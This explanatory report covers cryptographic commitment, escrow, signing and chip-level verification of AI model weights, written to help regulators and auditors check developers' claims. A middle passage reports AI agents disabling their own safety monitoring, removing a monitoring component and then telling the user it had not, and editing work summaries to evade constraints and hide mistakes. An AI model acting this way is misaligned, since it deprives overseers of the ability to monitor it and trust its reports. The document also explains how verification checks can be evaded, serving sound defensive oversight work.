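# Escrow and Cryptographic Commitment of AI Model Weights to Independent Parties

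## What model weights are and why outsiders cannot see them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. Together with the model's code, they determine its outputs. For the most capable commercial models, a single company creates the file of weights, changes it and runs it on machines it controls. Escrow and cryptographic commitment can give outsiders some control over that file or a way to verify it. In escrow, the company deposits the weights with an outside party, which may use or release them only under agreed conditions. In a cryptographic commitment, the company publishes a short value computed from the file that does not reveal its contents. Anyone who later receives the file can use this value to check that it is the one the company committed to. Safety tests, audits and international agreements all concern particular models, and at present outsiders mostly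 have to trust the company about which model is involved.

The developer is the company that trains and serves the model. The verifier is the outside party that checks the developer's claims, such as a regulator, an auditor or another government. A custodian is an outside party that holds a copy of the weights, or part of the key to an encrypted copy. One body could fill both outside roles, but a custodian with a full copy must guard it against theft, while a verifier may need only a published fingerprint of the file.

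### From a training run to a file

Current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one node affects the next. If a node receives the values 2 and 3 over connections with weights 0.5 and −1, it computes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2 and passes on some simple function of that sum. Large models do this with billions of weights or more. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. Nobody can read through those numbers and tell what the model will do.

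*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes how developers produce a model's weights. The developer first collects and filters training data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the training program runs through that data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. At intervals it saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint. Engineers keep checkpoints so that they can resume a run after a hardware failure, but a series of checkpoints also records how the final weights developed.

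Pre-training yields a base model, which the developer then refines in post-training. Post-training methods include fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal favours some outputs over others. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. "The model" at this stage is therefore a set of checkpoints, or saved versions of the weights, and a safety result from one checkpoint may not hold for the one the developer releases.

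Developers keep changing a model's weights after release, fine-tuning them again to fix problems or add abilities. They also make reduced-precision copies, in which each weight takes up fewer bits, so that 0.7312 might become 0.75. Such a copy costs less to run and may behave almost exactly like the original, but the file is entirely different. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that the serving software combines with the main ones, can change a model's behaviour considerably while the main file stays identical. In distillation, the developer trains a second model on the outputs of the first, and the second can acquire many of the first one's abilities without sharing any of its weights. Confirming that two files are identical therefore gives a verifier only partial evidence that the models behave the same way.

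### What answers under a model's name

Most people use a model by sending text to a service and receiving text back, and never handle the weights file. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and other software. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what may sit behind a single public model name: the weights, system prompts (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text), retrieval software that looks up documents, classifiers that screen for misuse, settings, serving software, hardware, and the routing that decides where each request goes. Providers can update any of these separately and keep the name.

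Model names do not always correspond one-to-one with sets of weights. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. The name Fable 5 also covers more than one set of weights, because a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that a classifier flags as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic tells users when this happens, and its early data showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that reduced false alarms without changing the model's name.

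Settings and prompts also affect a model's output, as users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, found in the spring of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 because some users faced very long waits, then reversed the change on April 7 after complaints that the tool seemed less intelligent. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter. Combined with other prompt changes, the new line hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later. The company's engineers had begun looking into complaints in early March, but at first they struggled to distinguish the problem from ordinary variation in feedback, and neither their own use of the tool nor their tests reproduced it. A verifier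 who lacked the engineers' full access to the system and saw only its outputs would have found it much harder to work out what had changed, or whether the weights were involved.

Sometimes the weights themselves change. Ristea and Mavroudis write that OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable in April 2025 after a training update, which the company rolled back within four days. The name GPT-4o did not change, so researchers who had tested the model a week earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Regulators had a similar problem after reports in late December 2025 that Grok, xAI's model, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, but it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI replaced it with.

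Ristea and Mavroudis define the missing property formally. Let *i* be a model name, and let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration it leads to on occasion *c*, where an occasion includes the time, user and region. The name is stable over a set of occasions *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. Under this definition, a safety finding contains two claims. The first is that some configuration had a safety property, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack. The second is that people who use the name later will reach that configuration. Good testing can establish the first claim without supporting the second. In Ristea and Mavroudis's measurements, even dated OpenAI model names did not consistently lead to the same configuration.

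### Origin, change and use

Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then download the file and compare copies. The developers of the strongest models mostly do not, for respectable reasons. The weights are the valuable product of a very expensive training run, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or train its safeguards away. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets. They also point out that the public and policymakers therefore know little about how developers build, test and safeguard the most advanced models, and least of all about systems that companies use only internally.

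What a verifier would want to know about weights it cannot see comes down to three questions.

- **Origin:** did these weights come from the training run that the developer declared?
- **Change:** are they still the same weights?
- **Use:** are they what answers users and does the developer's internal work?

The origin of the weights matters when a rule concerns training itself, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on certain data, because a developer could present genuine weights with a false account of how they were trained. Change matters to an auditor who examines a model before its release and later wants to know whether the public is getting the same one. Use is the broadest of the three questions because it includes models that the developer has never disclosed to anyone.

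Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A file may be unchanged since the developer finished it but come from a different training run than the one declared. It may also be unchanged and come from the declared run while another model handles all the traffic.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division in the context of arms control. It examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI, and separates declared (self-reported) uses of large-scale computing from undeclared ones. For declared uses, a verifier has to confirm that trained models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the models have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, it has to confirm that all work at known data centres is accounted for and that no hidden data centres exist. Checking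 for undeclared uses has little to do with any weights file the developer has handed over, which is one reason the question of use is the hardest to settle.

### Why the developer's own records may not be enough

A developer has records that bear on all three questions: training logs, saved checkpoints, release histories, and lists of which machines ran what. These records are probably accurate in most cases, but the developer can alter them and has a stake in what they show. Baker and colleagues argue that even well-meaning developers face competitive pressure to give safety less weight, and they cite reports that leading AI companies have fallen short of promises to invest in safety, suppressed whistleblowers, and rushed products to release. None of that amounts to forging records about weights, but it does suggest that a regulator or a rival state would be unwise to base an agreement on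 records that the other side can edit.

A newer problem for honest developers is that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little human involvement, now do much of the engineering at leading companies, including work on the software that keeps the records. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during coding work, according to an ABC report carried by The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Another removed a monitoring component from a program and then told the person it was working for that it had not. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds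 that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, and that it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an earlier disclosure that relates more directly to record-keeping. An unreleased OpenAI model edited the summaries it used to carry its work forward, in order to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances. In a separate case, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during its training to cover up mistakes.

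These incidents are limited evidence. OpenAI found and published them itself, it warned that such reports do not show how often its models misbehave, and it did not rank the two October cases among its most severe, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* notes. As far as the accounts show, no weights file or record of one was involved. But the incidents suggest that a developer could hand over a false record in good faith, because an agent wrote or changed it and no person noticed. In the post that accompanied the earlier disclosure, OpenAI called for "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves".

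Once an outside party holds a record, the developer's staff and agents cannot tamper with it. But the record is only as reliable as it was when the developer handed it over, so it matters a great deal how early that happens and who computes the record.

### Hash, commitment, escrow and attestation

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 64 characters long, which a standard public procedure computes from the file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible. A made-up case is the easiest way to see what this and the other basic tools can and cannot do.

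Suppose a developer finishes a weights file on March 1. An auditor tests the model that month, the developer releases it to the public in April, and in September it gives someone dangerous help that it refused to give in the tests. The auditor wants to know whether this is the same model it tested.

If the developer computed a hash in March and recorded it in an internal log, the auditor can check the file that the developer now produces against the log. A match means little, because the developer could have replaced both. Publishing the hash in March would have been a commitment. The developer could not now pass off a different file as the old one, and the hash would have revealed nothing about the weights. But if the auditor ran its tests through a remote connection and never handled the file, it has only the developer's word that the published hash belongs to the model it tested.

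A commitment also does not preserve the file. If the developer has deleted the March weights or refuses to show them, the auditor has only the 64-character hash and cannot rerun the tests. With escrow, a custodian who received a copy in March can let the auditor repeat the tests in September, whatever the developer has done with its own copy. The custodian should compute the hash of the file it receives, because otherwise nobody would notice a wrong file until it was needed.

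The auditor cannot learn from the published hash or the deposited copy what was running on the developer's machines in September. That requires attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software and data it has loaded. If a processor's statement for the day of the incident contains the March hash, that processor had loaded the March weights. The statement covers only that processor, and the developer may have thousands of others that produce no statements. The auditor also has to trust the hardware and whoever set it up.

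Even with all of this, the auditor might not know how the developer trained the model. A file from a forbidden training run can be hashed, deposited and loaded just like any other, so evidence of the model's origin has to come from the run itself, preferably while it is in progress.

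## Committing to a set of weights with a hash

The developer in the March example committed to its weights by publishing a single 64-character hash. The hash is enough to expose a swapped file, but a verifier who wants to check a small part of the file has to read all of it. The hash also does not cover the settings or the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works with, and changing either can change the model's answers. A hash on the developer's own website has no reliable date. A few extra steps using standard cryptography deal with these problems.

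### From a file to a root hash

A hash depends on the exact bytes of a file, and the same weights have different bytes in different file formats, so the parties first have to agree on a format. Safetensors files contain only numbers and labels for them. Pickle, an older Python format, can also contain instructions that run when someone opens the file, which makes it a poor choice for weights that a verifier will later load. The parties also have to agree on the hash function and the order of the files. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) presents a signing library that goes through a model's files in alphabetical order and hashes them with SHA-256 or BLAKE2, two standard functions. SHA-256 turns any input into 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters.

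Next the developer cuts the file into blocks of equal size, hashes each block and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. Take a file of four blocks, A to D. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the developer computes:

- H(AB) = H( H(A) ‖ H(B) )
- H(CD) = H( H(C) ‖ H(D) )
- root = H( H(AB) ‖ H(CD) )

The root is again 32 bytes long and depends on every bit of the file. To prove later that block C was in the file, the developer gives the verifier C, H(D) and H(AB). The verifier hashes C, joins the result to H(D) and hashes again to get H(CD), then combines that with H(AB) and compares the result with the root it already has, all without seeing A, B or D. In practice, programmers put one marker byte in front of blocks and a different one in front of joined hashes, so that nobody can present an inner node of the tree as a block.

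A 1 TB file in blocks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes) has about 954,000 blocks, which are the leaves of the tree. Each level halves the number of hashes, and 2²⁰ is the first power of two above 954,000, so the tree is 20 levels deep. The opening proof for one block contains one neighbouring hash per level. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. If the developer instead hashed a single list of all the block hashes, a proof would have to include every other hash on the list, about 30 MB.

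Hashing and signing a large model takes minutes. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 1 TB file in 800 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, while saving the same file took 4,151 seconds. The files of Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest open models at the time, totaled 2,276 GB and took about 1,941 seconds, including 0.6 seconds for signing. Disk speed was the main constraint. The team's library hashes a simple list of 1 GB chunks, but a tree of 1 MiB blocks would add little work, because combining the 954,000 block hashes of a 1 TB file in pairs means hashing only about 61 MB more.

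### Hiding and binding

A commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot make it match a different file (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*).

A hash commitment is binding only because finding two files with the same root takes too much computing power. A cheating developer would need such a pair, perhaps a cautious model for the auditor and a less cautious one for customers. The developer could choose both files, which makes the search easier than matching a file that someone else has fixed, but the best general method against SHA-256 still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions, are unsuitable because researchers have found pairs of different files that share a hash.

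A plain hash does not fully hide a file, because the same file always gives the same hash and anyone who can guess the file can confirm the guess. Nobody will guess a terabyte of new weights, but a settings file may be short enough to guess, and some weights are already public. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) mentions that Cursor's Composer 2 was partly built on Kimi 2.5, a model from a Chinese startup. If a company built on a public model, left some of its files unchanged, and published a plain hash of each file, a competitor could detect the reuse by hashing the public files and comparing the results.

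The developer can prevent this by mixing in a random string, called a salt, before hashing. Each block *B* gets its own 32-byte salt *s*, and its leaf is H(*s* ‖ *B*). A single salt for the whole file would be simpler, but the developer would reveal it the first time it opened a block. Anyone could then use the salt to test guesses about a neighbouring block, whose hash is in the opening proof. Separate salts add 32 bytes to each opening. The developer can generate them all from one secret key, but if it loses the key, it can't recompute the root even from the right file. A custodian who holds the file for later checks also needs the key.

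Openly published weights need no salt, since the aim there is for everyone to be able to recompute the hash.

### Checking a sample of blocks

A verifier with the root can check a copy of the weights without reading the whole file. It picks *k* blocks at random, asks for each one with its proof, and compares the results with the root. Suppose that someone has altered a fraction *f* of the blocks since the commitment. One random block is intact with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent picks are all intact with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one altered block is therefore

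P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 1% of the blocks differ, a verifier who checks 459 randomly chosen blocks has at least a 99% chance of finding a difference (*k* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, rounded up). The formula doesn't depend on the size of the file.

| Share of blocks altered | Blocks to check for a 99% chance | Data to read |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 46 MB |
| 1% | 459 | 481 MB |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 4.8 GB |
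| 0.01% | 46,050 | 48 GB |

Sampling works well for detecting widespread changes. Ordinary fine-tuning of a whole model changes weights throughout the file, so checking a handful of blocks would usually expose it. Small changes are much harder to find, and a few well-chosen ones could matter a good deal. If only one block is different, the verifier has to read 99% of the file for the same confidence. A verifier worried about such changes should hash the whole file, which takes minutes once it has access. The main advantage of sampling is confidentiality, because a verifier who checks 459 blocks sees only about 0.05% of the weights.

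The verifier has to choose the blocks itself, and the developer must not be able to predict which ones it will choose. The blocks also have to come from the copy being checked, because a developer who has kept the original file can answer every request from that file even if its servers are running different weights.

### The signed manifest

A model is usually a folder of files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends listing every file's hash in a manifest and signing the manifest once. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if a publisher signs each file separately, users can mix signed files that were never meant to work together, and every signature will still be valid. For a model behind a commercial service, the manifest should also cover the system prompt and any adapters.

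The signer digitally signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This makes it hard for the signer to disown the manifest later.

Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer worked with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, on a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented the format. An OMS signature is a separate file, so signing does not change the model's own files. Red Hat describes the signature file as a set of layers, with a central statement that lists the path and hash of every model file. An envelope joins that statement to the signature, and an outer bundle adds whatever a checker needs, such as a public key, a certificate or a log entry. In Red Hat's demonstration, a small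 IBM model passed the check after signing, but failed after Red Hat deleted one configuration file.

OMS hashes whole files, or portions of extremely large ones, so a developer who wants 640-byte proofs for 1 MiB blocks would have to build that hash tree separately and record its root with the manifest. The format uses unsalted hashes because it is designed for files that people download. To commit to secret weights, a developer could keep the manifest private and publish only a salted hash of it.

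### A date the developer cannot change

OMS lets signers choose their keys, but Google recommends Sigstore, a set of public signing services, as the default. Sigstore's design follows Certificate Transparency, which engineers created after the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Certificate Transparency records every certificate in public logs, where website owners can spot false ones. Sigstore does the same for signatures on software and, more recently, on models.

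In the process Meiklejohn and colleagues describe, the signer's program generates a new key pair, and the signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity and is typically valid for ten minutes. The program signs the hash and sends it with the signature and certificate to Rekor, a log that anyone can add entries to but nobody is supposed to remove them from. Rekor is itself a Merkle tree, and it returns a proof that the tree contains the new entry. The signer can then delete the private key.

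The entry's timestamp shows that the manifest existed by that date, though it may be older. A public entry also makes it harder for a developer to give different people different accounts. If the developer showed one root to an auditor and another to a regulator, and each insisted on a log entry, both roots would be on public record.

This depends on everyone seeing the same log. An operator could keep two versions and show each to a different audience. Witnesses, outside parties who check the log and sign its current root, make that harder. Debian wiki notes from a 2025 meeting about transparency logs call for more than one log, in case one goes down, and for several witnesses, partly to spread trust among them. The certificate authority also needs protection. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore flaw that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

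A developer can also give the root directly to the verifier and get a signed, dated receipt. This keeps competitors from learning when a new model was ready. But third parties have to trust the verifier and the developer about the date, so this arrangement suits a regulator better than it suits two rival states.

### Who signs models now

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Customers can check a model with free software after downloading its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate. IBM signs every checkpoint of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. OpenSSF reports that Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, has also integrated OMS and worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that automatically signs models as their authors upload them. Red Hat's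 *Chapter 2. Technology previews* describes a trial feature that checks a model's signature before running it.

Signing has been less popular where it takes extra effort. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of the platform's models.

These companies mainly want to protect customers from outsiders. The same paper mentions 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens that attackers could have used to upload malicious models under other people's names. In that setting, the publisher is honest but someone between it and the customer may not be. When the goal is to oversee AI developers, the publisher is the party under examination. A signed and logged manifest is still useful because the developer cannot quietly replace or backdate it, but the signature is no evidence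 that the developer's description of the model is true. A signature is also limited as evidence of who released a file. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out that a software release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one.

Signers also have to monitor the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a way to stop a rogue employee from releasing models in the company's name, but the log helps only if someone notices the false entry. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* therefore advises signers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity. If a developer's AI agents do much of the release work, this monitoring would also be a check on the agents.

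### Copies with different hashes

When two hashes differ, you can't tell from the hashes whether the files are unrelated or differ in a single bit. This is a problem because developers rarely serve the exact file that came out of training.

Quantization, the conversion to fewer bits per weight, changes practically every block. Re-sharding, or dividing the same weights among a different number of files, leaves every number unchanged but still changes the file hashes. It happens for mundane reasons, such as file size limits. Red Hat notes that Hugging Face recommends files of around 20 GB and accepts none above 50 GB, so a 1 TB model would become about 50 files there, however the developer stores it internally. The developer could avoid this problem by hashing each named array of weights in a fixed order instead of hashing each file. An adapter causes the opposite problem, because a manifest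 that leaves it out will match when it should not.

CoSAI proposes a new signature for every altered version, whether it was retrained, fine-tuned, distilled or quantized, along with a signed record of how it was made. The record has the form "model X has been generated by following process P with inputs I", plus the identity of whoever vouches for it. For a quantized copy, the inputs would be the root of the original weights and any data used in the conversion, and the process would be a particular program with particular settings. A chain of these records can link the copy on a server to the weights that an auditor examined. If a fault is later found in the original, the chain also identifies the copies that may share it.

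A link is more useful if someone can check it. Many conversions to lower precision give the same result every time, so a verifier with access to the original can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Fine-tuning is much harder to retrace and raises the same difficulties as retracing a full training run. Comparing files doesn't help with a distilled model. If a quantized copy will answer users, the auditor should preferably test that copy, even if its origin is well documented.

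Many existing copies have no such records. According to Help Net Security, Cisco's Model Provenance Kit looks for signs of common origin in the models themselves. It first compares their architectures, meaning the layout of their layers, and if that is inconclusive, it extracts five signals from the weights. One is the geometric arrangement of the numbers that represent words and parts of words, which is specific to a training run and survives fine-tuning. The kit treats models with identical architecture specifications as related without looking at their weights. That seems risky because, as the same article notes, a configuration file cannot show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently. The kit's evidence of common origin is also weaker than a matching hash, and a verifier needs access to both sets of weights to use the kit.

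### Committing before the test

Since public model names are unstable, an auditor needs a better label for its test results. The root of a manifest can serve, provided that the developer commits before it sees the test. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer commits to the complete manifest.
2. The auditor draws fresh test data.
3. The auditor tests the committed model.
4. The auditor signs a certificate that contains the root, the date, the results and a hash of the test data.

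The order of the first two steps is essential. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) report that a model certified at over 99% accuracy scored under 30% on fresh data. To fix this, they propose a protocol called commit-sample-prove, which makes the test data independent of both the model and its training data.

In this protocol, the developer sends the auditor a commitment to its model before the auditor draws *n* random examples from the kind of data on which the model is supposed to perform well. The developer then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model reaches the required score on those examples, so the auditor never sees the weights. Such proofs still require a lot of computation for very large models. An auditor who can load the weights on a machine it controls can compute the root and run the test directly.

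Luck and colleagues work out how large the sample size *n* has to be. Let *t* be the highest acceptable error rate and δ a margin for chance. The auditor accepts the model if its measured error rate is at most *t* + δ. Because the model was fixed before the auditor drew the sample, a standard statistical bound limits the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than δ to at most 2e^(−2*n*δ²). A model whose true error rate is at most *t* will therefore almost always pass, and one whose true error rate is above *t* + 2δ will almost always fail. With 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points, or 40,000 examples and a margin of one, either kind of mistake has a probability below 0.001.

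Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and uses 40,000 examples. If it measures 6% or less, it accepts the model and can be confident that the true rate is no higher than 7%. Halving this one-point margin takes four times as many examples. Tests of dangerous abilities often have far fewer examples, since experts may have to write each question. With 500 questions, the same formula gives a margin of almost nine percentage points at the same confidence, so a pass gives little information about small differences.

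The calculation holds only if the developer fixed the model without knowing the sample. Public benchmarks don't meet this condition. Private test data meet it for the first audit, but a developer that sees the data during that audit can use them to make the next version. Luck and colleagues conclude that a sound auditing system needs a continuing supply of fresh data. Supplying it is probably the most expensive part of the procedure, and cryptographic tools don't reduce that cost.

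The guarantee also covers only average performance on the kind of data the auditor drew. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 100,000, then by the spot-check formula, 40,000 random questions have only a 33% chance of producing at least one such answer. People who want dangerous answers also don't ask questions at random. Auditors therefore also need testers who deliberately search for failures, and the commitment helps those testers by establishing which model failed.

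Once the auditor has signed the certificate, the developer cannot transfer it to another model. CoSAI allows for such statements, in which an identity vouches that a model has a property, such as a test score. A regulator who later receives the weights can recompute the root and check whether the certificate applies to them. Because the certificate also contains a hash of the test data, the auditor cannot change the questions afterwards if the result is disputed.

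### What a matching hash leaves open

A developer can commit to as many models as it likes. If it logs 20 roots in March and opens only one in September, it may have chosen the one that suits it best. If the roots must be recorded in a public log, others can count them, as long as the developer uses a single identity. A verifier who receives roots directly can number them and require a stated purpose for each, such as "the version for release on April 10".

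A hash also cannot show that the developer trained the model honestly. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that signing alone gives a user no information about how a model was produced or what it does. Google likewise assumes in its case for signing that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. An early signature shortens that interval, but verifying the training run requires separate commitments or proofs.

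A hash or signature also doesn't show that a model is safe, since a developer can hash and sign a dangerous model like any other. Test scores in a manifest are claims by whoever signed them, so a developer's own scores deserve about as much trust as they would in a press release. An independent auditor's certificate is better evidence, within the limits of the test.

A hash also does not prove that a developer is actually running the committed weights. Software such as Red Hat's can refuse to run a model whose signature does not match, which protects operators who want that check. But a developer that serves its own model controls the software and can switch the check off on some or all of its machines. Balan and colleagues describe how a developer could instead prove to a user that a particular answer came from the committed weights, but this covers only the answers for which the developer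 produces a proof.

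## Tying committed checkpoints to the training run

A developer could commit to weights that did not come from the declared run, and no one could tell from the hash. If the developer commits only once, after training ends, it can also take as long as it likes to make up a training history that fits those weights.

Commitments made during training make it harder to fake the training history. Suppose the developer logs a hash of the training data before training starts and then logs the root of a checkpoint every day. Months later, a verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the first leads to the second. To pass this check with a false history, the developer would have had to prepare it during the real run, without knowing which part the verifier would pick.

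For such a check, the developer must keep a training transcript, a record that would let someone retrace the run. It contains the training data in the order of use, the settings (such as random seeds and the size of each adjustment to the weights) and a series of checkpoints. The transcript might still describe a different run from the one the chips carried out, and repeating the whole run to find out would take as much computation as the original.

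### Snapshots from the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how governments could enforce rules on large training runs, at home or between rival states, by starting from the chips. The procedure has six steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage.
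2. The firmware hashes the copy. It keeps the hash in a part of the chip that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run and gives the verifier hashes of its contents.
4. Inspectors choose some of the developer's chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
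5. For each hash, the developer has to identify the transcript that the snapshot belongs to. The two sides then test whether training as described in the transcript would have produced the snapshot.
6. If it would, the inspectors use the transcript to check compliance with the rules, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on certain data.

The snapshots have to come at random moments because a developer that knew the schedule could load false weights just before each one. One chip holds only part of a large model, called a shard, but a shard still contains millions or billions of weights. Even with each weight rounded to a single bit, a shard of a million weights could take 2^1,000,000 forms, so a false transcript will not reproduce the right one by chance. A developer that refused to account for a shard would arouse suspicion, as a company does when it refuses a financial audit.

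The verifier can check the training run without seeing the data or the weights. Shavit proposes doing this on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the real files onto the cluster, where software compares them with the hashes reported earlier and repeats parts of the training. The verifier learns only whether the checks succeeded.

The transcript also has to follow rules that prevent a developer from claiming that a snapshot was just the random starting point of a run that had not begun, or from reporting one long run as several short ones, each below the legal limit. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a public procedure generates from a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them. The firmware could also log a hash of the settings and data at the start, before the developer can know what the weights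 will be when a snapshot is taken.

Several engineering problems remain. Training programs store weights in different parts of a chip's memory, and the firmware has to find them. The chips in a run are synchronized, so pausing one can delay the rest. The same chips are also used for other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish that from training, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. The design also relies on a register of who owns which chips, so unregistered chips require other methods.

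### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip with a snapshot from the forbidden run. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect in each period is

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)] × *m*/*T*, with *q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fm*)).

Here *H* is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, *a* is the number of operations one chip performs per day, *T* is the length of the run in days, and *C* is the number of chips the developer owns. Each chip takes *f* snapshots per day on average. The inspectors come every *m* days and want to catch the run with probability *p*.

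A run of *H* operations in *T* days needs *H*/*aT* chips, so dividing by *C* gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The chance that this chip took at least one snapshot during the period is 1 − e^(−*fm*). The product of these two chances, *q*, is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The rest of the calculation follows the same reasoning as checking random blocks of a file, and the factor *m*/*T* accounts for runs that last through several inspections.

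Take a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, an earlier projection that Shavit cites for a model with a trillion weights. The developer owns 100,000 chips, each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a 30-day run within 30 days of its end. The hardware figures are from 2023 and assume NVIDIA's H100, at 10¹⁵ operations per second:

- One chip performs 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.
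- The run takes about 1.47 million chip-days, or about 49,000 chips for 30 days. That is 49% of the developer's chips.
- The chance that a chip has taken a snapshot in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.
- So *q* is about 0.466, and *s* = ln 0.1 / ln 0.534 ≈ 3.7.

The inspectors need to examine 4 chips every 30 days, or about 49 a year. Shavit's table gives 60 for this case, which fits a run spread over a whole year on about 4,000 chips, where the formula gives 59.01. Inspecting 4 chips every 30 days would still have about an 85% chance of catching that slower run, so a developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer.

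Faster chips make the inspectors' job harder, because the same run uses fewer chips. If each chip were three times as fast as an H100, the inspectors would need to examine 14 chips every 30 days. But the formula assumes that chips always work at full speed. Real runs are less efficient, so they need more chips and are easier to catch.

If the legal limit on a training run is *H* operations, a snapshot from the first *H* operations doesn't show a breach, because the developer could have stopped at the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2*H* operations. A verifier who wants to catch smaller breaches can put half the limit into the formula and inspect more chips.

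The method requires far fewer inspections to catch very large runs than small ones. With the same 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would take about 24,300 inspections a year. Shavit also estimates that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for any run of about 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors who each check 1,000 chips. This estimate assumes that each chip is three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

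### Repeating parts of the run

After inspectors find a snapshot, they still have to test the transcript. Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed for ownership disputes (*Proof-of-Learning*, 2021). A company that suspects someone of stealing its model could use it to show that it has the training record and the suspect does not.

Training adjusts the weights in steps, each based on one batch of data. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps, along with the settings, a list of which data went into each batch, and hashes of those data. The developer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and can publish it with a date. The training data can stay private until the verifier asks for particular batches.

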